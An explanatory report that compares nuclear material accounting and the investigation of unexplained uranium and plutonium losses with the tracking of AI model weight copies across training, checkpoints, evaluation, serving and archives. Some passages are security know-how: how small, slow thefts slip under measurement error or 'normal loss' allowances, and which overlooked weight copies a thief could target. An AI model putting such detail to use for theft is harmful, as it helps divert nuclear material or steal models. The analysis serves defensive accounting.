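An annual balance at this plant is almost useless for detecting an 8 kg loss, because the alarm is nearly as likely to sound when nothing is missing as when 8 kg is. To detect a loss of that size with 95 per cent probability, the plant would need to measure its balance with a standard error of about 2.4 kg, or 0.03 per cent of throughput.

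Marvin Miller of MIT made this criticism in a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, a research group in Washington. His example was a plant then planned at Rokkasho, Japan, to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. His result was 246 kg, slightly lower than the one above because the plant's expected plutonium throughput was slightly below 8 tonnes. He argued that the IAEA's goals were a reasonable test of whether safeguards worked, and that large plutonium plants could not meet them. GAO, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, had already found that federal reprocessing plants could not accurately account for material in spent fuel, process streams and waste.

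Miller's formula matched the IAEA's practice. The agency had acknowledged that it could not detect a single significant quantity at such plants and had adopted a looser goal based on what measurements could achieve. Lyman reports that this goal was left out of the IAEA's revised criteria of 1991 and its 2001 glossary. Some observers took the removal as a sign of higher standards, but Lyman suspected that it might conceal how poorly the method performed.

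A measured shortfall of about 123 kg would be enough to trigger the alarm. Lyman overstates the threshold when he writes that a diversion would have to exceed 246 kg before anyone could conclude with 95 per cent certainty that it had happened. That larger figure is the loss that the alarm would almost always detect. A state planning to take 100 kg would run about a one in three risk of an alarm, which might deter it, while a state planning to take 8 kg would run little risk of being detected by the annual balance.

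Lyman also argued that after the attacks of September 2001 people would accept more false alarms in return for better detection. But even if the plant accepted a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent, the loss it could detect with 95 per cent probability would fall only from 263 to 199 kg. Kuperman and colleagues, including Lyman, later pointed out that operators who get too many false alarms may start to ignore them or switch the system off.

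The 1 per cent figure matters more, because everything else in the calculation scales with it. Lyman notes that the IAEA's expected uncertainty for reprocessing plants was still 1 per cent in 2001, and takes this as perhaps the best sign that measurements had hardly improved since 1990. This is weak evidence, because the agency could have kept the same planning figure while instruments improved. But measurements would have to become about thirty times more precise for the annual balance to detect an 8 kg loss.

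### Closing the balance more often

A plant can also reduce the error by including less material in each balance. At 8 tonnes a year, about 154 kg of plutonium passes through the plant in a week, and 1 per cent of that is 1.5 kg. If this were the only error, a weekly balance could detect a loss of about 5 kg with 95 per cent probability. Miller himself concluded that weekly inventories could reveal an abrupt diversion of one significant quantity.

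A full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, including the cleaning, so operators who want weekly balances have to estimate the material in the vessels while the plant is running. This method, called near-real-time accounting, was already a prominent proposal when Miller wrote. Hakkila, Dietz and Shipley (1979) concluded in *The Role of Near-Real-Time Accounting in International Safeguards for Reprocessing Plants* that adding it to conventional accounting might meet the goals that the IAEA was then expected to set.

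How well it works depends on how much plutonium is in the vessels and how accurately staff can measure it. Suppose the vessels contain 300 kg at the start and end of the week, and each estimate has an independent error of 1 per cent, or 3 kg. The standard error then rises from 1.5 to 4.5 kg, and the detectable loss rises from 5 to 15 kg.

More frequent tests also mean more false alarms. With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate each week, a plant should expect two or three false alarms a year. To keep the chance of a false alarm over the whole year to 5 per cent, it would have to cut the weekly rate to about 0.1 per cent. If the weekly results were independent, that would raise the detectable loss to about 7 kg when the vessels add no error and 21 kg when they hold the 300 kg. The first figure is just below the significant quantity and the second is above it, but both are far lower than 263 kg.

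US law requires something similar of Category I plants, which must monitor each stage of processing separately. For the most portable material, the eCFR requires a test with at least a 95 per cent chance of detecting an abrupt loss of five formula kilograms, equivalent to 2 kg of plutonium, within three working days. For less portable material, the limit is seven days. Monitoring each stage separately keeps the amounts in each balance small and helps staff locate a loss. The rule does not apply to reprocessing plants, the type that worried Miller.

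Near-real-time accounting has also missed losses it should have caught. Lyman cites the Thorp reprocessing plant in Britain, where about 190 kg of plutonium leaked inside the building over several months before anyone noticed. The plant's operator had described the method as fully operational.

### Slow losses and sequential tests

More frequent balances help much less against someone who steals slowly. The IAEA calls a diversion abrupt when someone takes a significant quantity in one action, and protracted when small amounts add up to a significant quantity over the balance period. (A smaller amount taken at once may also count as abrupt if it is a large share of the inventory.) Someone who takes 8 kg over a year needs to take only 154 grams a week. In the best case above, that is a tenth of the weekly standard error, so no single week looks unusual.

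Adding up the weekly differences over a year gives the annual balance again, with the annual balance's error. Each week's ending inventory is the next week's beginning inventory, so the two cancel in the sum. This leaves the first inventory plus the year's additions, minus the year's removals and the last inventory.

The size of that error depends on how much of it is systematic. If the weekly errors of 1.5 kg were entirely random, they would partly average out, giving a standard error of about 11 kg for the year and a detectable loss of about 36 kg. If they all came from a constant bias of 1 per cent, they would add up to 80 kg, and the detectable loss would be 263 kg again. Weekly balances cannot remove that bias or distinguish it from a theft of 1.5 kg every week.

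Statisticians have developed sequential tests to make better use of a series of differences. Page's test keeps a running score, $S$, that rises when losses persist and never falls below zero:

$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - k)$$

Here $x_i$ is the inventory difference in period $i$ divided by its standard error, and $k$ is an allowance that staff subtract each period so that ordinary fluctuations don't accumulate. The alarm sounds when $S$ exceeds a threshold $h$.

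Suppose $k$ is 0.5, $h$ is 4, and seven successive weekly differences are 1.2, 0.4, 1.9, 1.1, 1.6, 0.7 and 0.9 standard errors. The score is 0.7 after the first week, then 0.6, 2.0, 2.6, 3.7, 3.9 and 4.3. The alarm sounds in the seventh week, although no single week's difference reached two standard errors.

The choice of $k$ determines which thefts the test can detect. A thief who took 154 grams a week would raise the average difference by only 0.1 standard errors, less than the allowance of 0.5, so the score would keep falling back to around zero. Staff could choose a smaller $k$, but they would then need a higher threshold to avoid false alarms, and the test would take longer to respond.

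Coleman describes two other ways of examining a series. The sequential probability ratio test compares the evidence for and against a trend, and can also show that more data are needed, but managers and regulators may find it hard to follow. Coleman's facility also uses a simpler chart of the cumulative difference since a chosen starting date, with limits at two or three standard errors calculated from the summed variances. The chart is easy to read, but it doesn't show whether there are enough data to support a conclusion.

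The raw sequence of differences can also help distinguish measurement error from theft. If staff underestimate an ending inventory by 3 kg, they see an apparent loss of 3 kg in that period and an apparent gain of 3 kg in the next, because one period's ending inventory is the next period's beginning inventory. A plant that isn't losing material therefore tends to alternate between small apparent losses and gains. Stolen material doesn't come back in the next period, so a run of losses is more suspicious than one large loss followed by a large gain.

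However, the starting date can mislead. Staff who have seen a steady apparent loss for years may conclude that their instruments have a constant bias and correct for it. If someone was stealing material throughout that time, the correction would hide the theft.

### Seals and cameras

The IAEA treats accounting as its fundamental measure, but its seals and cameras can help detect thefts too small to stand out from measurement error. A camera can record someone removing 154 grams even when the measurement error is 1.5 kg.

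Kuperman and colleagues report that some reprocessing plants have cameras over the spent fuel pools and where fuel moves to the chopping machines, and that plants have begun to put seals on tanks of plutonium solution. But much of a reprocessing plant is a complex network of pipes, valves, pumps and tanks that inspectors can't completely seal or film. Kuperman and colleagues therefore consider surveillance a useful supplement to better accounting, but not a substitute for it. After a gap in coverage, inspectors also have to measure the material again to find out how much is missing, because seals and cameras can't show this.

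Rokkasho was meant to combine all these methods. Lyman, writing during the plant's start-up testing, called its safeguards system the state of the art but had seen no report claiming that it could meet the IAEA's detection goals. Members of the team that designed the approach said its success depended most on full cooperation among the IAEA, the state and the operator. A government secretly diverting plutonium could not be expected to cooperate fully.

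## How unexplained nuclear losses are investigated

In 1978 the head of GAO reported that US agencies attributed most inventory differences to inaccurate measurements, material left in equipment and clerical errors. Theft would look the same in the books, so when a plant's inventory difference is too large, staff have to find the cause quickly in case it is theft.

According to *Monitoring Alarm Resolution Effectiveness* (Emeigh, Smith and Roberts, 1984), a plant investigating an unexplained loss needs procedures for identifying causes, criteria for accepting an explanation, and checks on the quality of the whole process. In *Resolution of Alarms for Loss of Bulk Nuclear Material*, investigators check whether the apparent loss is as large as the alarm indicated and look for accidental or deliberate errors in the accounts. They may conclude that a loss occurred, that an accounting error caused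 the alarm, or that the cause is uncertain.

### What starts an investigation

For a Category I plant, the Code of Federal Regulations counts three things as an alarm:

- an item that is out of place or shows signs of tampering
- a flow of nuclear material where there should be none
- a measurement that differs from its predicted value by more than a set threshold

Under the NRC's guidance, Category II plants must also investigate allegations, such as an employee's report of a theft, even if their books balance. Enrichment plants must watch for signs of secret production too, such as unauthorised cylinders or machines reconnected without permission. To close such a case, the operator has to establish that the plant did not make excess uranium enriched to 10 per cent, or any enriched to 20 per cent or more.

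The NRC suggests a warning level of 1.7 standard errors for inventory differences, well below the legal limit of three. Measurement error alone would push the difference past that level, in either direction, in about one inventory in eleven. A plant that takes inventory every nine months should therefore expect a false warning about once every eight years.

The warning level applies to apparent gains as well as losses. A large apparent gain means that the accounts contain a mistake, which could also be hiding a theft. The plant should treat an apparent loss as possibly real.

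### Working through a difference

Suppose a Category II plant processes uranium enriched to 19 per cent. Its active inventory is 2,400 kg of uranium-235, and the standard error of its inventory difference is 2.8 kg. Because the uranium is low enriched, the plant must investigate and report any difference that exceeds both three standard errors (8.4 kg here) and 9 kg of uranium-235. At the end of an inventory, 10.2 kg seem to be missing.

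Staff start with the records, which are quickest to check. They repeat the arithmetic and compare the entries with the original weighing tickets, laboratory results and shipping forms. They find that four cans containing 3.8 kg left the plant just before the count, but a clerk entered the shipment afterwards. The books were 3.8 kg too high, and correcting them reduces the difference to 6.4 kg. That is within the legal limit but above the warning level of 4.76 kg, so the search continues.

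Next, they recount the items. They find a can holding 0.95 kg that operators had filled from the production line on the morning of the inventory. Neither counting team had listed it, because each thought the other had.

They then remeasure containers that have no seal. The NRC expects a plant to correct the recorded value of any item whose new measurement differs from the old one by more than two standard deviations. If a seal shows signs of tampering, or a missing unsealed item is found, staff must measure the contents again before relying on the recorded value. In this example, remeasurement changes nothing.

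The fourth step is to look for holdup. The inventory team had assumed that the plant's filters still held 3 kg, as they did at the previous inventory, but a new radiation scan finds 5.1 kg. Only the extra 2.1 kg helps explain the difference, because the accounts already include the other 3 kg. If the scan has an uncertainty of 15 per cent, the true amount could easily be 0.8 kg higher or lower.

Finally, staff test for bias. Measurements of samples of known weight show that the scale used for incoming uranium has been reading 0.1 per cent high. It weighed 1,000 kg of uranium-235 during the period, so it overstated receipts by 1 kg.

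| Finding | Correction | Remaining difference | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of the inventory | – | 10.20 kg | 3.6 |
| Shipment entered late | −3.80 kg | 6.40 kg | 2.3 |
| Can that nobody listed | −0.95 kg | 5.45 kg | 1.9 |
| Unsealed containers remeasured | none | 5.45 kg | 1.9 |
| Growth in holdup | −2.10 kg | 3.35 kg | 1.2 |
| Bias in the scale | −1.00 kg | 2.35 kg | 0.8 |

The remaining 2.35 kg is less than one standard error, so the plant would normally close the case. Staff have shown that measurement error could account for the difference, but they have not found any missing uranium or ruled out theft.

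Investigators who look only for mistakes that shrink the loss, and stop once it is small enough, will tend to explain away real thefts. If these investigators had kept looking, they might have found a shipment recorded at too low a weight on arrival, and correcting it would have made the loss larger again.

Under the NRC's guidance, the plant must use objective evidence to assign a cause or probable cause to each indication of loss. Anyone who could have been responsible for the loss must not be the only or main person resolving it. Where possible, the investigators should also estimate how much material is involved, its form and when it could have gone missing.

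Some mistakes date from an earlier period. If the late shipment had happened before the previous inventory, staff would have to remove its effect from the current difference, which should reflect only what happened since that inventory.

### Tracing a loss to one part of the plant

An investigation is much easier if the plant's staff know where the loss occurred. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission revised its Category I rules in 1987, it noted that locating a loss more precisely helps to resolve the alarm and recover the material.

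Investigators can distinguish some causes of a loss by comparing separate balances for each area of a plant. Suppose staff record 2 kg more uranium moving from a blending area to a pressing area than actually moved. The blending area then shows an apparent gain of 2 kg and the pressing area an equal apparent loss, while the plant's total is unaffected. This matching gain and loss suggests that the transfer was measured incorrectly. If someone had stolen 2 kg from the pressing area, there would be a loss there but no matching gain in the blending area.

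Category I plants monitor each stage of processing separately. The Code of Federal Regulations requires them to investigate any difference at a single stage that exceeds both three standard deviations and 25 grams. If the standard deviation at one stage is 20 grams, staff must investigate a difference of more than 60 grams, although a loss that small would be undetectable in the plant's total. They must also analyse the sequence of results from each stage for a pattern of losses or gains.

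Frequent tests narrow the time of the loss as well. If a stage balanced on Monday and was short on Thursday, investigators have three days of access records to examine instead of six months' worth. The NRC expects Category II plants to be able to tell government investigators when the material may have left, what route it may have taken, and who could have been responsible. The plant has to provide relevant information even if investigators don't ask for it.

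### Reporting deadlines

Part 74 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the part that covers nuclear material accounting, set these deadlines as of June 2026:

| Event | Who must act | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery of a loss, a theft or an attempted theft | Any licensee with one gram or more | Report within 1 hour |
| Discovery of unauthorised enrichment | Enrichment plants | Report within 1 hour |
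| Alarm that suggests an abrupt loss of more than five formula kilograms | Category I plants | Telephone within 24 hours |
| Alarm still unresolved after the time allowed in the plant's approved plan | Category I plants | Telephone within 24 hours, or on the next working day after a weekend or holiday |
| Inventory difference above the legal limit | Category I plants | Investigate and report within 45 days of the start of the inventory |
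| Inventory difference above the legal limit | Category II plants | Investigate and report within 60 days of the start of the inventory |
| Inventory difference that fails the plant's statistical test | Category III plants | Resolve it, or report failure to do so, within 60 days of the start of the inventory |
| Discrepancy that the NRC finds in a plant's material reports | Any plant that files them | Resolve within 30 days of the NRC's notice |

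These deadlines may change. The 2025 executive order behind the NRC's proposed security rule calls for a wholesale revision of the agency's regulations, although the proposed rule does not list Part 74 among those it mainly concerns.

The one-hour rule does not apply to inventory differences. In the example above, 10.2 kg of uranium-235 seemed to be missing, slightly more than the 10 kg that the NRC treats as significant for that material. The plant would still have had until the sixtieth day to report the difference. If its investigators had concluded earlier that the loss was real, it would have had to report within one hour of that conclusion.

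The exception is reasonable because many differences turn out to be errors, but it gives an operator a reason to delay concluding that material is gone.

Under the NRC's guidance for Category II plants, 72 hours should generally be enough to resolve an indication of loss. A plant should report any indication that remains unresolved after 30 days, and the result of every investigation into an alleged theft. It has 90 days from receiving material to resolve a significant disagreement with the shipper. The guidance is not binding, but the plant's approved plan is, and US law provides criminal penalties for wilful violations of the main accounting rules.

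### Escalation

The Code of Federal Regulations requires a Category I plant to suspend the affected processing if a test suggests an abrupt loss of more than five formula kilograms, equivalent to 2 kg of plutonium. The suspension lasts until the plant has completed its planned response to the alarm. A continuous process may run for another 24 hours while staff check the records and calculations for mistakes. The plant may also keep operating if a shutdown would make the alarm harder to resolve.

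If the loss is real, the plant has to determine how much is missing, return any misplaced material if it can, correct the records and, where appropriate, change its system to prevent a similar loss.

Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff usually respond to a significant event within 24 hours, according to the agency's *Description of Requirements Under 10 CFR Part 74*, an older summary of the rules. If a plant reports a significant inventory difference, an inspector from headquarters usually visits to oversee how the plant resolves it. The agency can order a Category I plant to repeat its inventory. Such a plant must not tell its employees that a safeguards inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks it to.

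Under the NRC's guidance, Category II plants should halt all processing of nuclear material if a difference above the legal limit is still unresolved after 60 days, unless the agency authorises them to continue. This applies to apparent gains as well as losses. If a possible loss exceeds the significant quantity, the plant must shut down, clean out its equipment and remeasure all the unsealed material before it can close the investigation as unresolved. This is expensive and is the most thorough search the plant can make, but it can only find uranium that is still on site, such as in a pipe.

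### When nobody finds the cause

Even if the cause remains unknown, the plant adjusts its books as usual. After that, the missing material appears only in the record of past differences.

The US government has published such differences for its own stocks, which it built up largely for weapons, and they total 2.4 tonnes of plutonium and 3.2 tonnes of high enriched uranium. The plutonium total is 300 times the IAEA's significant quantity. The uranium total is about 0.4 per cent of the roughly 750 tonnes that the United States produced for military purposes.

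Charles Ferguson, a former president of the Federation of American Scientists, thinks discharges in waste and to the environment were most likely the main causes of the losses. He blames a Cold War emphasis on fast production over accurate accounting. His explanation is plausible because the apparent loss would grow every year if a plant consistently underestimated its waste. But repeated theft would have the same effect, so investigators can't rule it out from the totals alone.

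Even a thorough search does not always explain a loss. In 1969, staff in the US weapons complex flushed and inspected all the vessels, sumps and catch basins to try to explain an apparent loss of more than 40 kg of plutonium. They recovered less than a tenth of it, according to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at US weapons plants.

The best-known unresolved American case is NUMEC, a company that processed highly enriched uranium at Apollo, Pennsylvania, and could not account for a large quantity of it. Some officials suspected that the uranium had gone to Israel, while others thought it had been lost in waste or remained in the plant. Successive inquiries never fully explained the discrepancy, which did not prove theft but did not clear the company either. By the time investigators take up a case like this, a plant may have buried or discharged much of the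 waste they would need to measure.

By 1994, about 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for at the plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, Japan. Plutonium had built up in the equipment, but measurements of this holdup were too imprecise to rule out theft. Holdup was therefore only the most likely explanation until the operator recovered material and corrected the books.

### Losses that the accounts found and missed

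In 2005, critics worried that 29.6 kg of plutonium unaccounted for at Sellafield, the British reprocessing site, could reach terrorists. The UK Atomic Energy Authority replied that the figures for 2003/04 were within international standards of accuracy for such a facility, and that there was no evidence of a real loss. The reply was fair but incomplete, because measurement error that large could also have hidden a theft.

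The leak at Sellafield's Thorp plant, discovered the same year, was a real loss from the process, though nobody had stolen the material. The accounting data pointed to the leak only after about 190 kg of plutonium had escaped from the pipework. The accounts correctly showed that material was missing, but a correct figure is of little use until somebody acts on it.

In the months after the Soviet Union broke up, an employee at the Luch institute in Podolsk, near Moscow, repeatedly took small amounts of highly enriched uranium. The accounts did not reveal this because each amount fell within the losses that the plant accepted as normal. Soviet plants relied mainly on physical security and did not calculate inventory differences as Western plants did.

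An allowance for normal losses can hide theft. Suppose a plant lets workers write off 1 per cent of every 10 kg batch, or 100 grams, as a normal loss. A careful worker who loses only 40 grams can take the other 60 and report the usual 100. After 100 batches the worker has 6 kg, and the books still balance because the plant has recorded the stolen material as waste. Measuring the waste, as US plants are required to do, would expose the discrepancy, provided that someone other than the thief measures it.

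A small difference therefore does not prove that nothing was stolen. The police caught the Luch employee by chance, before the plant knew uranium was missing.

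## Where copies of model weights come from

Uranium enters a fuel plant through a receiving area, where staff can weigh it and open a record. Copies of model weights don't pass through a similar point, because software creates them inside the developer's own systems whenever it saves, moves, converts or loads a model, often without anyone deciding to make another copy. A developer who wants a complete ledger must first find out which processes make copies.

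RAND identifies five environments that hold weights: training, research, internal use, public access through an API (the interface customers' programs use to send requests), and on-premises deployment, in which another organisation runs the model independently. A successful model may pass through all five.

### Training

A large model doesn't fit in the memory of one accelerator, so training software splits it into pieces called shards. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways of doing this, which developers usually combine. Tensor parallelism divides matrices between accelerators, and pipeline parallelism gives consecutive layers to different machines. Data parallelism has several groups of accelerators process different training data at the same time. In its basic form, every group holds all the weights, but some software spreads a single set across the groups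 to save memory. The number of complete sets of weights in a training cluster therefore depends on how the engineers configured it.

According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), Arcee trained its Trinity Large model on 2,048 accelerators, with the weights split across groups of 128. If each group held a complete copy, the cluster held 16 copies at once. Another company, Prime Intellect, managed the cluster, so the weights were on a partner's machines before the model was finished.

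Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers, can add working copies of the weights. *RSIBench-Infra* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can speed up training and serving systems, lists the steps in such a job. The model generates answers, the software synchronises the updated weights, and an older or reference version of the model may process the same text for comparison. Some jobs also use a separate teacher model to score the answers. One job can therefore hold the weights being trained, a second set for generating answers and a third set that stays frozen.

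### Checkpoints and backups

Hardware fails often in large clusters. Han and colleagues report that Meta's training of Llama 3 had 466 interruptions in 54 days, or one every 2.78 hours, and that 419 of them were unexpected. A machine that fails loses whatever was in its memory, so developers save checkpoints, typically every few hundred training steps according to *BitSnap* (2025).

A full checkpoint is much larger than the weights alone. Training software commonly stores each weight in 2 bytes for calculation and keeps a more precise 4-byte version as well. The optimiser, the part of the software that adjusts the weights, keeps two running averages for each weight, at 4 bytes each. For a model with $\Phi$ parameters, the total is

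$$2\Phi + (4 + 4 + 4)\Phi = 14\Phi \text{ bytes}$$

Some systems save only the last three items. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) counts 12 bytes per parameter for these, or 840 GB for a model with 70 billion parameters. A thief who only wants to run the model can discard the optimiser's data and round the weights to 2 bytes each, which leaves 140 GB.

Developers keep these checkpoints in more than one place. Han and colleagues built a system that stores frequent small updates in the memory of the machine doing the work and of a neighbouring machine, and periodically sends a full checkpoint to remote storage. It clears old data from memory only once the corresponding full checkpoint is in remote storage, so old and new versions accumulate in memory if that storage is slow.

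ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, keeps its fastest backups on its training machines rather than in remote storage. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a system that saves each shard of a backup to the main memory and solid-state drives of both the original machine and a second one. The system picks a second machine outside the original's group because operators sometimes remove a whole group when they suspect a fault. The company used the system for training runs of one and three months on a cluster of 9,600 accelerators.

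Even an ordinary save to shared storage makes a temporary extra copy. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) reports tests in which the software first copied each accelerator's 10 to 15 GB shard of the checkpoint to the host machine's memory, then wrote the shards to shared storage while training continued.

### Evaluation and fine-tuning

Failure recovery accounts for only a small part of checkpoint use. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports how often ByteDance's AI platform had to reshard a checkpoint, or rearrange it for a different set of accelerators. Over six months, this happened 1,870 times to resume training, 13,080 times to move a model to another stage of training, and 19,844 times to evaluate a model. That is about 190 times a day, more than half of them for evaluation. The figures cover all the text, image and video models on the platform, so they don't show how many copies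 any one model had.

Resharding a checkpoint used to require a separate job that downloaded it, rearranged it and uploaded the result as a new checkpoint. The leftover files were hard to reuse because each fitted only one arrangement of accelerators. ByteCheckpoint rearranges the shards as it loads them and needs no intermediate file, although the evaluation machines still hold a working copy in memory. Wan and colleagues also note that users choose where to save checkpoints, from local disks for debugging to shared storage for formal training. A search of only the shared storage would miss the copies on local disks.

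After the main training run, developers fine-tune the model, which produces new versions rather than duplicates. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes this for the smallest model in a family of open models. The developers trained it on mathematics, then coding, then mathematics and coding again. They then used the last of these checkpoints to train two specialists in parallel, one for following instructions and one for science and engineering. They merged the two and trained the result once more. This makes eight versions of the weights, not counting any checkpoints saved within a stage.

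### Conversion and serving

Before releasing a model, engineers usually convert the weights into the format that their serving software needs, and often quantise them, storing each weight in fewer bits. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists one of Alibaba's Qwen models at 67.0 GiB with 16-bit weights and 34.9 GiB with 8-bit weights. (A GiB is slightly more than a GB.) The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) puts the minimum memory needed to serve that model at 646 GB in 8-bit form and 370 GB in 4-bit form. The 4-bit version lost about 2.5 points on each of two mathematics tests but kept 99.0 per cent of the 8-bit version's average score on eleven tests, so a thief would lose little by taking the smallest file.

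Organisations other than the developer can also make quantised copies of a model. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) used Red Hat's 4-bit version of Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Red Hat could make this version because Moonshot had published the weights. A partner that hosts an unpublished model could also make a quantised version if it has access to the files, and the developer might never find out.

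To serve the model, software reads the weights from storage into a machine's main memory and then into its accelerators, where they stay while the service runs. *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports tests of a later Kimi model on eight accelerators. The serving tasks in *RSIBench-Infra* use between one and 32 accelerators for models of up to 2.8 trillion parameters. Each group of accelerators holds one replica of the model, and a popular service needs many replicas.

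Many of these replicas run in data centres that belong to cloud companies. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CloakLM* that the developer then controls the serving software but not the hardware. They consider weights more exposed during serving than during training, because served weights sit in memory for long periods on other companies' machines, whereas weights in training change constantly and stay on a few tightly managed clusters. Serving replicas are probably easier to count, though, because they may stay in one place for weeks, while a backup in a training cluster may exist only until the next one overwrites it.

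Finally, developers archive finished models, often with the last full checkpoint so that they can resume training later. An archive at a second site protects against fire or accidental deletion, but it is also another place to guard.

### Copies that nobody is looking after

RAND's study lists 38 ways of stealing model weights, one of which is to find an additional, less secure copy and so avoid the defences around the main one. Some of these copies are made deliberately, such as backups or research teams' local copies, but the security team doesn't know about them or hasn't protected them properly. Others survive by accident, such as old training checkpoints, files left over from a job, or a copy that a researcher meant to delete.

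Ordinary computer maintenance creates more copies. A machine that serves a model may cache the weights on its local disk so that it can restart quickly, and the cache can remain after the service moves to another machine. Storage systems take snapshots, which preserve the contents of a disk at one moment, so a file deleted on Tuesday may still be in Monday's snapshot. When a program serving a model crashes, the operating system may save the contents of its memory to a file, called a crash dump, for engineers to study. That file can contain weights even if its name doesn't indicate it.

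Weights can also leave a job on faulty hardware. In one case at ByteDance, an evaluation task froze and the system removed six machines from the cluster. Several days of tests showed that two had defective processors. Any shards on the six machines' drives would have left with them unless someone wiped the drives.

Weights can also leak from accelerator memory. RAND cites LeftoverLocals, a flaw disclosed in January 2024 that let one program read data, possibly including weights, from another program's accelerator memory.

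RAND's evidence that neglected copies lead to theft comes from incidents involving other kinds of data. A laptop stolen from a US government employee held the personal records of 17.5 million veterans and service members. Attackers reached Uber's user data through backups in a less secure system. In 2017 a Heathrow Airport employee dropped a USB device containing confidential security plans in the street. A frontier model is too large to lose in quite that way, but its size gives only limited protection. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 TB of confidential data, the size of 19 copies of a 2 TB model, through an access token that gave wider permission than intended. The data included backups of employees' workstations.

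### A census of one model

A hypothetical model with one trillion parameters has 2 TB of weights at two bytes per parameter. A full training checkpoint takes up 14 TB, though this can range from roughly 12 to 16 TB depending on whether the software leaves out the 2-byte weights or also saves other training data. Training lasts 90 days and the developer saves a checkpoint every three hours, producing 720 checkpoints (90 × 8). The developer then quantises the finished model to one byte per parameter and runs 500 replicas of 1 TB each.

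The other entries below are assumptions. The training cluster holds 16 complete sets of weights and two full backups in memory. Staff evaluate one checkpoint a day, produce 30 fine-tuned versions, and save the final model in six converted files. Each replica has a cached file on local disk, and the archive holds two full checkpoints.

| Where the copies are | Copies | Size of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
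| Accelerators during training | 16 | 2 TB | 32 TB |
| In-memory backups during training | 2 | 14 TB | 28 TB |
| Periodic checkpoints | 720 | 14 TB | 10,080 TB |
| Evaluation | 90 | 2 TB | 180 TB |
| Fine-tuned versions | 30 | 2 TB | 60 TB |
| Converted files | 6 | 1 TB | 6 TB |
| Serving replicas | 500 | 1 TB | 500 TB |
| Caches on serving machines | 500 | 1 TB | 500 TB |
| Archive | 2 | 14 TB | 28 TB |
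| **Total** | **1,866** | | **11,414 TB** |

The 18 copies in the first two rows disappear when training ends. If nobody deletes anything else, 1,848 copies remain. The periodic checkpoints take up 88 per cent of the space but make up only 39 per cent of the copies. An administrator who searched for copies by disk usage would find the checkpoints quickly but could easily overlook the caches.

The estimate of 720 checkpoints is probably low. If a cluster saved a checkpoint every three hours and failed at random times as often as Meta's did, each failure would erase more than an hour of work on average. Saving every 30 minutes would reduce that loss and produce 4,320 checkpoints. Developers can limit how many they keep by deleting old ones.

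A checkpoint from the first day of training is of little use to a thief, but one from the last week may be nearly as good as the finished model. If tests showed that only checkpoints from the last 30 days were capable enough to be dangerous, the developer would have 240 to track closely.

The census also does not show how often copies are replaced. If each replica restarts once a week, the developer creates 26,000 replicas a year to keep 500 running. If a training step takes ten seconds and the software backs up every step, it makes about 780,000 backups in 90 days, although only a few exist at any moment. Category II nuclear plants may exempt short-lived items from their checks. A developer could not safely do the same for short-lived copies of weights, because a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer a 1 TB file in about 13 minutes.

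### What counts as one copy

Two auditors could report very different totals for the same disks if one counted files and the other counted checkpoints. With shards of 10 to 15 GB, each 14 TB checkpoint in the census would consist of roughly 930 to 1,400 files, and all 720 checkpoints would total between 670,000 and a million files. A copy has to be enough to recover a working model, so it takes a complete set of shards to make one. The ledger still needs to record where each shard is, because a thief could collect a complete set from several places.

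Some checkpoints are complete only in combination with older ones. *LayerCheck* (2026) describes a system for fine-tuning that saves a layer in full only when it has changed significantly since the last save. To restore the model, the software assembles layers saved at different times. Because the latest file may contain only a few layers, only the assembled set is a copy of the model. The system made checkpoints up to 22.6 times smaller in total, and after a restart the model's training error differed by at most 0.54 per cent from that of an uninterrupted run. This result suggests that a thief who gathered shards from slightly different moments in fine-tuning might still get a usable model.

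An encrypted file of model weights should count as a copy for as long as its key exists anywhere. The file is useless without the key, but a thief can take it now and look for the key later. The ledger should therefore list the file and record which key opens it.

Small fine-tuned add-ons are different. Instead of changing all the weights, a developer can train a small correction to them. For a matrix $W$ with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, a common method trains two thin matrices and adds their product:

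$$W' = W + BA$$

If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, the add-on contains 2 × 10,000 × 16 = 320,000 numbers, compared with 100 million in $W$. Nobody can recover $W$ from $A$ and $B$, so the add-on is not a copy of the original model. But anyone who has the original can use the add-on to produce the fine-tuned version. The developer should register the add-on as a component and name the model it belongs to. A model whose weights have all been fine-tuned and a quantised model are each copies in their own right, even though neither file is identical to the original.

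### Models trained on another model's outputs

A rival can also acquire some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. The new model has its own weights and may differ in size and architecture. It isn't a copy under the definition used here, and no ledger of copies would record it outside the developer's organisation.

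Developers routinely distil their own models. The final training stage of the small K2-Horizon model used a form of distillation, and in one training task in *RSIBench-Infra*, a model with 8 billion parameters learns from one with 32 billion. The developer would list the distilled model separately in its ledger.

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI warned about unauthorised distillation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They call the technique legitimate in general but accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of using it maliciously. They allege that since at least late 2024 these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and have hidden their activity by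 spreading the requests across cloud providers, resellers and shared accounts.

The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the advisory itself dates R1 to early 2025. This conflict doesn't refute the general allegation, but it is a reason to be cautious about the advisory's account of which models were used to train which.

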